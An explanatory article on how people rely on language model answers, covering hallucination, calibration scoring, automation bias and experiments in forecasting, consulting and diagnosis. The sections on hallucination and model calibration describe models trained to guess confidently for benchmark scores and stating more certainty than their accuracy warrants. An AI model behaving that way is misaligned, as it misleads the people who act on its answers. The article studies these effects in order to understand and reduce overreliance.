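# Relying on language models: when their help improves judgment and when it produces false confidence

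## What happens when a person takes an answer from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known products built on these models. People ask them about symptoms, contracts, homework and investments, and then act on the answers. Researchers use the term "reliance" for letting a model's output shape what one believes or does. Reliance can improve a person's decisions, but it can also make the person more confident without making them right more often. People can't tell which has happened from feeling that they were helped. Finding out requires experiments in which somebody knows the right answers and has a way to score confidence.

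### Why a wrong answer can be well written

A model generates text piece by piece. It computes a probability for every possible next piece from the words so far, picks a likely one, adds it and repeats. Developers set those probabilities by running the program over an enormous body of text and adjusting it until its predictions fit what came next. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, gives the example of a sentence about the year in which the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. A model that completes it with 1776 has reproduced a fact from its training text. If the words so far are not enough to bring up the fact, the same procedure still fills the blank with a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination.

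*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can write well and still get facts wrong because style is easier to learn than some facts. A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur throughout its training text, but it can't learn birthdays this way because nothing about a name predicts a date. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts. All three were wrong, though they were in the day-and-month format the question had requested.

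Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They consider a task in which a program must label statements as valid or as errors, with half of each kind. Any language model can do this task if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least about twice the rate at which it mislabels statements. Two correction terms loosen the bound, but they are small when wrong statements far outnumber right ones (each person has 364 wrong birthdays) and when the model's probabilities fit the training text overall. It follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this first stage of training should give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

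Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Developers who tune a model to score well on these tests train it to guess, often by giving a specific date when the honest reply would have been "sometime in autumn".

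When a language model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation is not independent evidence that the answer is right. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Those models are old and the exact rates are out of date, but a model still writes each sentence to fit the ones before it, so a justification that follows an answer tends to fit that answer, right or wrong.

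### From question to belief

Reliance begins when a person decides to ask the model. The person reads the reply and judges it using whatever they have, such as some knowledge of the subject, the look of the text, or perhaps an outside source. They then adopt the answer or override it, meaning they reject it after seeing it, though they may also ask again or leave the matter open. They end up with a belief held with some degree of confidence, which determines whether they check further and how much they stake on being right.

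People's judgments of a model's answers leave few traces. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 real exchanges in which a user wrote back after a model's answer. When the answer contained something checkable, users asked for support or disputed it in 28.7% of replies. That figure doesn't measure how often people check, because the records don't include clicks or visits to other websites. A user who looked the matter up and then carried on counts as accepting the answer.

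Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as being willing to make oneself vulnerable to somebody else, while reliance is what people do with the advice they get. The two can easily differ. An employee with an hour left before a deadline may use a tool she distrusts, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the factors other than trust that drive reliance. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about reliance. It is even weaker evidence about whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, a point that Raees and Papangelis (2026) emphasize in their review of the field, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

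### Scoring confidence

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. If they are perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers they are 80% confident in are right. Discrimination is the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

Suppose Anna and Ben take the same ten answers from a model, and both state how likely each answer is to be right. Six answers are right and four are wrong. The squared gap in the table is the stated confidence minus the outcome, squared, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

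| Answer | Outcome | Anna's confidence | Squared gap | Ben's confidence | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | right | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | right | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 4 | right | 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 5 | right | 50% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 6 | right | 30% | 0.49 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 7 | wrong | 90% | 0.81 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 0.49 | 50% | 0.25 |
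| 9 | wrong | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 10 | wrong | 30% | 0.09 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Mean | 60% right | 60% | 0.284 | 60% | 0.124 |

The simplest score is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive score means overconfidence, or more precisely overprecision, which is being more certain than the evidence warrants. Anna and Ben both score 60 − 60 = 0, so by this measure neither has a problem.

The Brier score distinguishes Ben from Anna. It is the mean of the squared gaps between each confidence value and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is zero, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Ben's 0.124 is good, while Anna's 0.284 is worse than that 50% baseline. She used the same ten confidence values as Ben, but she was no more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones, averaging 60% on both.

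Anna is calibrated only on average, since she said 90% twice and was right once. But strict calibration would not have shown her which answers were wrong. If she had said 60% for all ten, she would have met the definition exactly, with a Brier score of 0.24, and still not have known which four to throw out, which is what someone needs to know when deciding which answers to act on.

Researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Anna scores 0.5 and Ben scores 0.96.

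Real readers have performed more like Anna. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, the readers' AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. So the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations did not convey it to readers. Most of these readers lacked expertise in the subjects, and the models are now old, so the gap may differ for experts or newer models.

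The confidence a model reports can also be inaccurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had eleven models state how sure they were across several sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

### The usual experiment

Researchers study how a language model affects people's judgment by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and by controlling whether its answers are right. The first study in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gave 359 participants seven puzzles that invite a quick, wrong answer. Of these participants, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chatbot they could use on each puzzle. Those with the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random,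 and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short rationale either way.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call adopting a chatbot's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Average confidence was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it.

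The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so accuracy in the group that had it averaged roughly 51%, slightly above that of people working alone. If the confidence ratings are read as probabilities, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 20 points without the chatbot and by about 26 with it. The chatbot therefore raised accuracy a little and confidence by more. Participants gave only one overall rating at the end, so the study can't show whether they felt less sure of the particular answers that were wrong. It also can't show how often people make mistakes in ordinary use, where experimenters don't set the share of wrong answers.

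In a more common design, participants first answer by themselves, then see the machine's advice, and then can revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Recording the first answer lets researchers see whether the advice changed it, which they can't tell from the final answer alone. The most informative cases are those where the first answer and the advice differ. Good reliance requires people to switch when they are wrong and the advice is right, and to keep their answer when they are right and the advice is wrong, so researchers count how often they do each.

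Asking people to write down an answer first makes the studies somewhat less realistic, because someone with a chatbot open may well skip that independent thinking. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, and seven used a simulated system.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Physicians offered unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference measures the effect of flawed advice compared with unaltered advice. Because no group worked without the model, the trial does not show whether either group would have done better alone.

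### From cockpit alarms to prose

Concern about relying too much on machines is older than language models. In aviation research in the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied what happens when a computer monitors a pilot's instruments. They called the resulting errors automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Mosier's definition, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, against other evidence or without looking for any.

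An automated aid can raise a person's overall performance and create new errors in the same session. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation with 100 events to respond to. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told them that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid gave no alert, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Yet over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for those without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds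 evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, and says its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Skitka's students had a second source in plain view, which a chatbot user often lacks. A language model supplies both the claim and the argument for it, and a user who asks "are you sure?" is asking the same program. Its output is also harder to accept or reject whole. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a reply can be partly right, so a reader may accept its general direction while doubting one figure. In a long conversation, the model's wording can shape how the user frames the problem before any recommendation appears, in which case a two-step experiment has no uninfluenced initial judgment to record. A cockpit aid covers a handful of gauges, whereas a chatbot takes questions on anything and, as Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026), "rarely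 says a subject is outside its area".

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent prose itself makes people more credulous, but reports that none of the studies it found had tested this directly. Wrong suggestions can mislead people even without prose. In a mammogram study that the review describes, radiologists saw a suggested category for each image, which they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Fluent wording may add to this effect. Measuring how much it adds would require comparing answers that have the same content but different wording.

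## Enhancement and distortion: how to tell better decisions from mere confidence

The radiologists in the mammogram study did well when the tool's suggestion was right and badly when it was wrong. Whether people like them gain from such a tool depends on how often it errs, how well they would have done without it, and what they do with the confidence it gives them. Calling its effect "enhancement" or "distortion" means taking all three into account.

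Enhancement is reliance on a model that helps a person make better decisions than they would have made without it, while their confidence still matches their accuracy. Distortion is reliance that makes their decisions worse, or makes them so overconfident that they act badly as a result.

Both definitions compare a person's decisions with the model to the same person's decisions without it. In an experiment, being without the model usually means working alone. In ordinary life, the person might instead consult a search engine, a colleague or a textbook, and a model that helps more than working alone may not help more than those. A decision includes how much to commit to an answer as well as which answer to pick, so a rise in accuracy does not by itself show enhancement.

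### How a more accurate person can end up worse off

Suppose a person acts on an answer by staking an amount x on it, somewhere between 0 and 1. The stake could be money, or weeks of work on a plan that makes sense only if the answer is right. A right answer returns x and a wrong one returns nothing. Either way the stake costs x²/2, so each further bit of stake costs more than the last, as when someone gives up spare evenings first and paid hours later. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected payoff is

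px − x²/2

Raising the stake slightly adds p to the expected return for every unit added, and adds x to the cost. It therefore pays to go on raising the stake until x equals p, and no further. But the person does not know p. She has only her confidence, q, so she sets x to q. Her expected payoff becomes

pq − q²/2 = (p² − (q − p)²)/2

Multiplying out the bracket on the right shows that the two sides are equal. The p² term is a reward for accuracy, and the (q − p)² term is a penalty for the gap between confidence and accuracy. The calculation simplifies a welfare argument in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025). The top row below gives the figures for that paper's participants when they worked alone, and the other two rows are invented.

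| Case | Accuracy (p) | Confidence (q) | Expected payoff | Payoff if q equalled p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.217 | 0.218 |
| With a model, fairly sure | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.252 | 0.259 |
| With a model, certain | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.245 |

The person who is certain gets 70% of her answers right, compared with the 66% she would get right alone, but she still ends up with less. This is distortion, even though a study that scored only her answers would show an improvement.

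Overconfidence must be quite large to cancel a gain in accuracy, at least in this model. Someone who is right 70% of the time stays ahead of the person working alone until her confidence passes about 94%. The penalty grows with the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is less than 0.001 for a gap of 4 points, 0.007 for 12 points and 0.045 for 30 points. Underconfidence is penalized equally, so someone who is right 70% of the time gets 0.200 whether she is 40% or 100% confident.

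The person who is fairly sure fits neither definition neatly. She decides better than she would alone, so this is not distortion. But her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 12 points, so she does not fully meet the definition of enhancement and loses a small part of her gain.

Confidence matters when it determines how much someone invests, or how long a patient continues a treatment before seeking a second opinion. It doesn't matter when the size of the action is fixed. In a multiple-choice exam with one mark per question, a hesitant right answer earns as much as a certain one, so a score of 70% is better than 66%.

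Overconfidence also matters in yes-or-no choices, where a small excess can change the decision. Suppose checking an answer takes ten minutes and always catches a mistake, while a missed mistake wastes an hour. Checking is worth it whenever the chance of error is above one in six, so a person who is more than 83% sure will skip it. The fairly sure person in the table is 84% sure, so she skips it, but her answers are wrong 28% of the time. She loses about 17 minutes per answer on average to save ten, whereas the same overconfidence lost her almost nothing in the staking example.

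The formula assumes the same confidence in every answer. People are surer of some answers than others, so their average payoff is half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score. (A right answer pays q − q²/2, which equals (1 − (1 − q)²)/2, and a wrong one pays −q²/2. Averaging these over all the answers gives the result.) Anna and Ben had the same accuracy and the same average confidence, but Anna would earn 0.158 per answer and Ben 0.238, because Ben staked more on the right answers. So a model could improve someone's decisions by showing them which answers to doubt, even if it didn't increase the number they got right.

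### Two people with the same correct answer

Clara and David each ask a model for the growth rate of a shop whose sales rose from 80 to 100. It answers 25%, and both submit that figure. Clara noticed that the increase of 20 is a quarter of 80, while David only copied the number. If the model had divided by 100 instead and answered 20%, Clara would have rejected the answer, but David would have submitted it.

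On this one answer, the model may even have helped David more than Clara. She could have worked out the figure herself, so her decision is no better than it would have been without the model, whereas David might have got it wrong. The definitions give sensible results only when we apply them to how a person uses the model over many answers, including wrong ones.

Suppose David and Clara would each be right 70% of the time alone, and the model is right 90% of the time. David copies everything and gets 90%. Clara corrects half of the model's errors and gets 95%. Copying can be a sound policy for David as long as the model is right more often than he is. Now both move to a subject where, unknown to them, the model is right only 60% of the time. Clara falls to 80%, which is still better than she would do alone, but David falls to 60%, which is worse. If he is 95% confident in both subjects, his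 payoff under the staking formula drops from 0.404 to 0.119. Working alone with 70% confidence would have given him 0.245.

David still works the same way, and nothing in how he works would alert him to the difference. To tell him apart from Clara, someone has to see what each of them does with a wrong answer, because a long run of correct answers doesn't distinguish them. This is why experimenters such as Shaw and Nave plant wrong answers on purpose.

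### Two forecasting experiments that seem to disagree

Forecasting is a good test of these ideas because neither people nor models can look up the answer. The results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 online participants predicted on November 21, 2023, what six numbers would be at the end of December. The numbers included a share index, the dollar's price in rubles, migrant and refugee arrivals in Europe across the Mediterranean, and the computing speed of the Bitcoin network.

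Two groups could consult GPT-4-Turbo. For one group, the model had hidden instructions to act as a "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The instructions were to start from the base rate, meaning how often similar things had happened before, and to state its uncertainty. For the other group, the hidden instructions were to neglect base rates and be overconfident. A control group had DaVinci-003, a much weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

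Forecast errors were 24% smaller with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group and 28% smaller with the overconfident one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is odd because, when asked for its own forecasts, the overconfident assistant was further off on all six questions. It overestimated the Mediterranean arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the superforecasting assistant. Yet the people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group, so many presumably did not adopt its number. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through a numerical forecast makes people think harder, even when the forecast is poor.

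The researchers also give a less flattering explanation. Many participants seem to have thought the Bitcoin question asked for the price of a bitcoin rather than the network's speed, and entered numbers that were far too low. The overconfident assistant's users gave a median forecast five orders of magnitude higher, which happened to be nearer the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers had not planned to exclude it, and they call for a replication.

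Everyone in the study had a language model; the control group used a weaker one that did not forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues also caution that their data therefore cannot rule out that the assistants made people forecast worse than they would have with no model, though they think this unlikely. Participants gave a single number for each question, without saying how sure they were. The experiment is good evidence that a capable assistant can improve forecasts, but it can't show whether people's confidence still matched their accuracy.

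*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports the contrary result. About 300 managers and executives saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast what it would be a month later. Half then discussed the share in small groups, while the other half consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to anyone. Everyone then gave a revised forecast.

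*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) summarizes a study in which people who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, while the peer groups' revisions were more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. That is a weak measure, since a person who copies a number from a chatbot also copies its decimals.

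The accuracy result is much less secure than one might expect from a study with 300 participants. Everyone forecast the same share for the same day, so a single price determined which group was more accurate. Suppose both groups had started at $140, then the ChatGPT group moved to about $145 and the peer groups to about $138. The peer groups would be more accurate if the share closed at $130, but the ChatGPT group would be more accurate if it closed at $150. Adding participants would not fix this problem; the study would need to cover more shares and more months.

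The finding that ChatGPT users raised their forecasts while peer groups lowered theirs does not depend on where the price ended up. Separate evidence also suggests that the upward shift was no accident. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models asked to forecast returns expect recent trends to continue too strongly, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The models were also too optimistic and gave forecast ranges that were too narrow. A chart of Nvidia's rise would invite the mistake of extrapolating the trend, and the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data to correct it.

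Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study compared. Schoenegger and colleagues compared a capable model with a weak one, while Parra-Moyano and colleagues compared a model with discussion among people, who bring independent views and, the researchers suggest, a wish not to look naive in front of colleagues. The executives in the ChatGPT group gained a chatbot but missed those discussions, so we can't tell from the difference between the groups which mattered more. Comparing the executives' later forecasts with their own first ones is a cleaner test, and on that occasion their forecasts got worse after they used ChatGPT.

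The assistants differed as well. One of Schoenegger's had instructions to look up base rates and state its uncertainty, while the executives had an ordinary chatbot and a chart of the rising share price. Across six questions on unrelated subjects, a model's errors also have some chance of pointing in different directions. Quite possibly both results are right, and a model helps people forecast many kinds of number but pushes them the wrong way on a fashionable share.

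### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. It found both a gain and a loss with the same model and the same kind of worker. The journal version appeared in March 2026, but the experiment used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, so the model's failures are weak evidence of which tasks a model would fail at today.

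The "jagged frontier" in the title is the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm. The researchers call it jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. They assigned 385 consultants to work that they had found in advance tests to be inside the frontier, and 373 to a case they had designed to be outside it. In each arm, some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and the rest had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

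The work inside the frontier consisted of 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Human graders gave consultants without AI an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 5.68 for those with GPT-4 and 5.86 for those who also had the training. Consultants with AI also completed 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. Those who had done worse on an earlier task without AI gained the most, but the stronger half gained too. Students of footwear and industrial design later regraded the answers and found a larger benefit.

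For the case outside the frontier, consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a financial spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how to read it. The researchers and the firm revised the case until GPT-4, given all the materials, reached the wrong conclusion.

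Consultants without AI chose the right brand 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those with GPT-4 and training. Both GPT-4 groups also spent less time on the case, about 31 minutes without training and 26 with it, compared with 38 minutes for consultants without AI.

Training in how to use GPT-4 was associated with slightly better work on the shoe tasks and more wrong answers on the brand case. The further drop in correct answers, from 70.6% to 60%, is less certain than the other results, since a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in twelve if the training had no effect. It is still a warning about such training, because the materials showed people how to get more out of GPT-4, which is a different skill from noticing when its analysis is wrong.

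Graders who did not know the right answer rated the recommendations written with AI as more coherent and persuasive, even when the consultant had picked the wrong brand.

The brand case counts as distortion even without a measure of confidence, because the decisions got worse. It doesn't show how common such cases are, because the researchers looked for a task on which GPT-4 would mislead people, found one and tested only that one. A consultant's week presumably includes both tasks where GPT-4 helps and tasks where it misleads, but the researchers did not try to estimate the proportions. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did establish that well-paid specialists, working in their own field with bonuses at stake, could not reliably tell which kind of task they had.

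### People with AI compared with AI alone

The result of a single experiment depends heavily on the task chosen, so it helps to pool many experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

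"Augmentation" means that people with AI do better than people alone, and "synergy" means that they do better than either people or AI alone. Augmentation corresponds to the first half of enhancement, better decisions, but neither term measures confidence.

On average, the combinations of people and AI achieved augmentation but not synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues measured both with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combinations scored 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, so using only the stronger of the two would have given better measured results on average.

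The benefit of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which had the same interface and equally accurate AI advice for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
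|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If the errors of people and AI were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds, so a person who always knew which one to believe would be right that often. People came within 5 points of that accuracy on birds but fell 19 points short on hotel reviews.

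The hotel reviews also show why the choice of baseline matters. AI help raised people's accuracy by 14 points over what they managed alone, but letting the AI decide would have been even more accurate. Which comparison matters depends on whether people can hand over the decision, and in medicine or law they often can't.

The type of task mattered too. For decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the shortfall against the better of the two was 0.27. Creative work such as writing showed a gain of 0.19, but this figure was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

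These figures describe an older kind of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the systems analyzed were classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and that the experiments came before the strongest language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who did that analysis, have since repeated it for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers. The run of October 26, 2026 covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

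The pattern was the same. People with generative AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task than when both worked on all of it. The 0.35 figure deserves less weight, because only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the models covered are probably well behind those of late 2026.

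Studies that pool the answers of people and models overcome this limit more easily. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems outperformed groups of only people or only AI systems. People and AI systems made different errors, which partly cancelled out, so people's knowledge evidently still added something to the AI's. A person alone with a chatbot has a harder job because she must decide which of two conflicting answers to keep.

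Some newer evidence suggests that people can manage this in conversation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right. Of the two models tested, both from 2024, GPT-4o alone got 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, a synergy that the pooled studies did not find on average.

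Copying can't explain all of the improvement. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, and a model that was worse than the typical participant still helped. People switched from a right answer to a wrong one on an estimated 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama, but they switched from wrong to right at least twice as often.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to a 2021 experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. People with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have had by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation explains the difference in results between the experiments. Conversation may well help, since a person can question a step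 or supply something the model missed, and the model gets another attempt. But the two experiments also used different AI systems and different questions.

Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment is a reason not to rely too much on conversation to protect people from a model's errors. Their participants also had a chatbot, and when it gave wrong answers they did worse than people working alone. The chatbot was following instructions to give those answers, whereas a model that makes a mistake without such instructions may correct it when a user objects. How well discussion protects people probably depends on whether the user thinks to object and whether the model then corrects itself.

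Riedl and Weidmann separately estimated how well each person worked alone and with AI, and found the two abilities only moderately related. People whose messages showed more attention to what information the AI had, and what else it needed, did better with it but no better alone.

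## Overprecision: being more certain than the evidence allows

A person who consults a model has to judge how good its answer is and how good her own would have been. She can overestimate either, and psychologists call both mistakes overconfidence. The word also covers other mistakes, so two studies finding that AI makes people overconfident may have measured different things.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

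Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Overestimation is thinking you performed better than you did, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is thinking you ranked higher than you did, as when a student believes her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her.

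Overprecision is being too certain that one's belief is right. Suppose 100 students are each 90% sure that they scored below 5 on the quiz. If that confidence is justified, about 10 of them will be wrong. If 20 of them scored 5 or higher, the group was overprecise, even though its members expected low scores.

The three mistakes can push reliance on a model in opposite directions. A doctor who wrongly thinks she reads scans better than the software will ignore good advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject recommendations they should have accepted. But someone who is overprecise about an answer she took from a model relies on it too much and doesn't check it.

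### What "how sure are you?" measures

Most researchers ask people how sure they are of each answer. One classic study asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Suppose a woman picks "liqueur" and says she is 90% sure, but she is right only 70% of the time on questions like this. The 20-percentage-point gap counts as both overprecision, because she is too certain of her belief about absinthe, and overestimation, because she overrates her chance of having answered correctly.

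To separate the two, researchers need a question on which a person could show one without the other. A single two-option question doesn't allow this. To be overprecise while underestimating herself, the woman would have to be far too sure that she had picked the wrong option, but then she would have picked the other one.

Questions about a whole test can distinguish overprecision from errors in estimating performance. Michael and colleagues give the example of a student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed. She underestimates her performance and is overprecise about it. Researchers can detect this by asking for her likely score and then how certain she is of it.

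Interval questions can show separately whether a person's guesses are off and whether the person is too certain of them. A researcher might ask for a range that the person is 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. The river is about 6,650 kilometers long, so someone who answers "5,000 to 5,500 kilometers" has guessed too low and given too narrow a range. Over many such questions, the middle of each range shows whether the person's guesses tend to be high or low, and the share of ranges that contain the right answer shows whether the person is too certain. In the research that Moore and Healy reviewed, people's 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

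Mean confidence minus accuracy is calculated from people's confidence in single answers, so it doesn't separate overestimation from overprecision. A person deciding how much to rely on one answer can ignore the difference, because either error leads her to rely on it too much. The difference matters more when she is deciding whether she could do the task without help next time.

### Models on hard and easy questions

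Almost all tests of models use the single-answer method too. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models and found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Five were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The other six were ordinary chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All eleven are well behind the best models of late 2026.

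The gap averages nine points but varies widely by subject. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the law-school admission test, which they answered correctly 58.6% of the time. Every model except the smallest was underconfident on science trivia and reading passages, which were much easier for them.

The LifeEval test was designed to vary only in difficulty, because logic problems and science trivia differ in other ways too. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US government life tables give the real probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real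 probability was 92.0%.

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is an imperfect measure of one's chance of being right, and imperfect measures tend to be less extreme than what they measure. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but accuracy falls further. From the hardest to the easiest LifeEval questions, the real probability rose by 82 points and the models' confidence by only 46. A straight line through the two results suggests that the models were too sure when the real probability was below about 66% and not sure enough when it was above.

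Researchers can therefore find almost any level of overconfidence by choosing harder or easier questions. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their nine-point gap is partly due to the difficulty of their questions.

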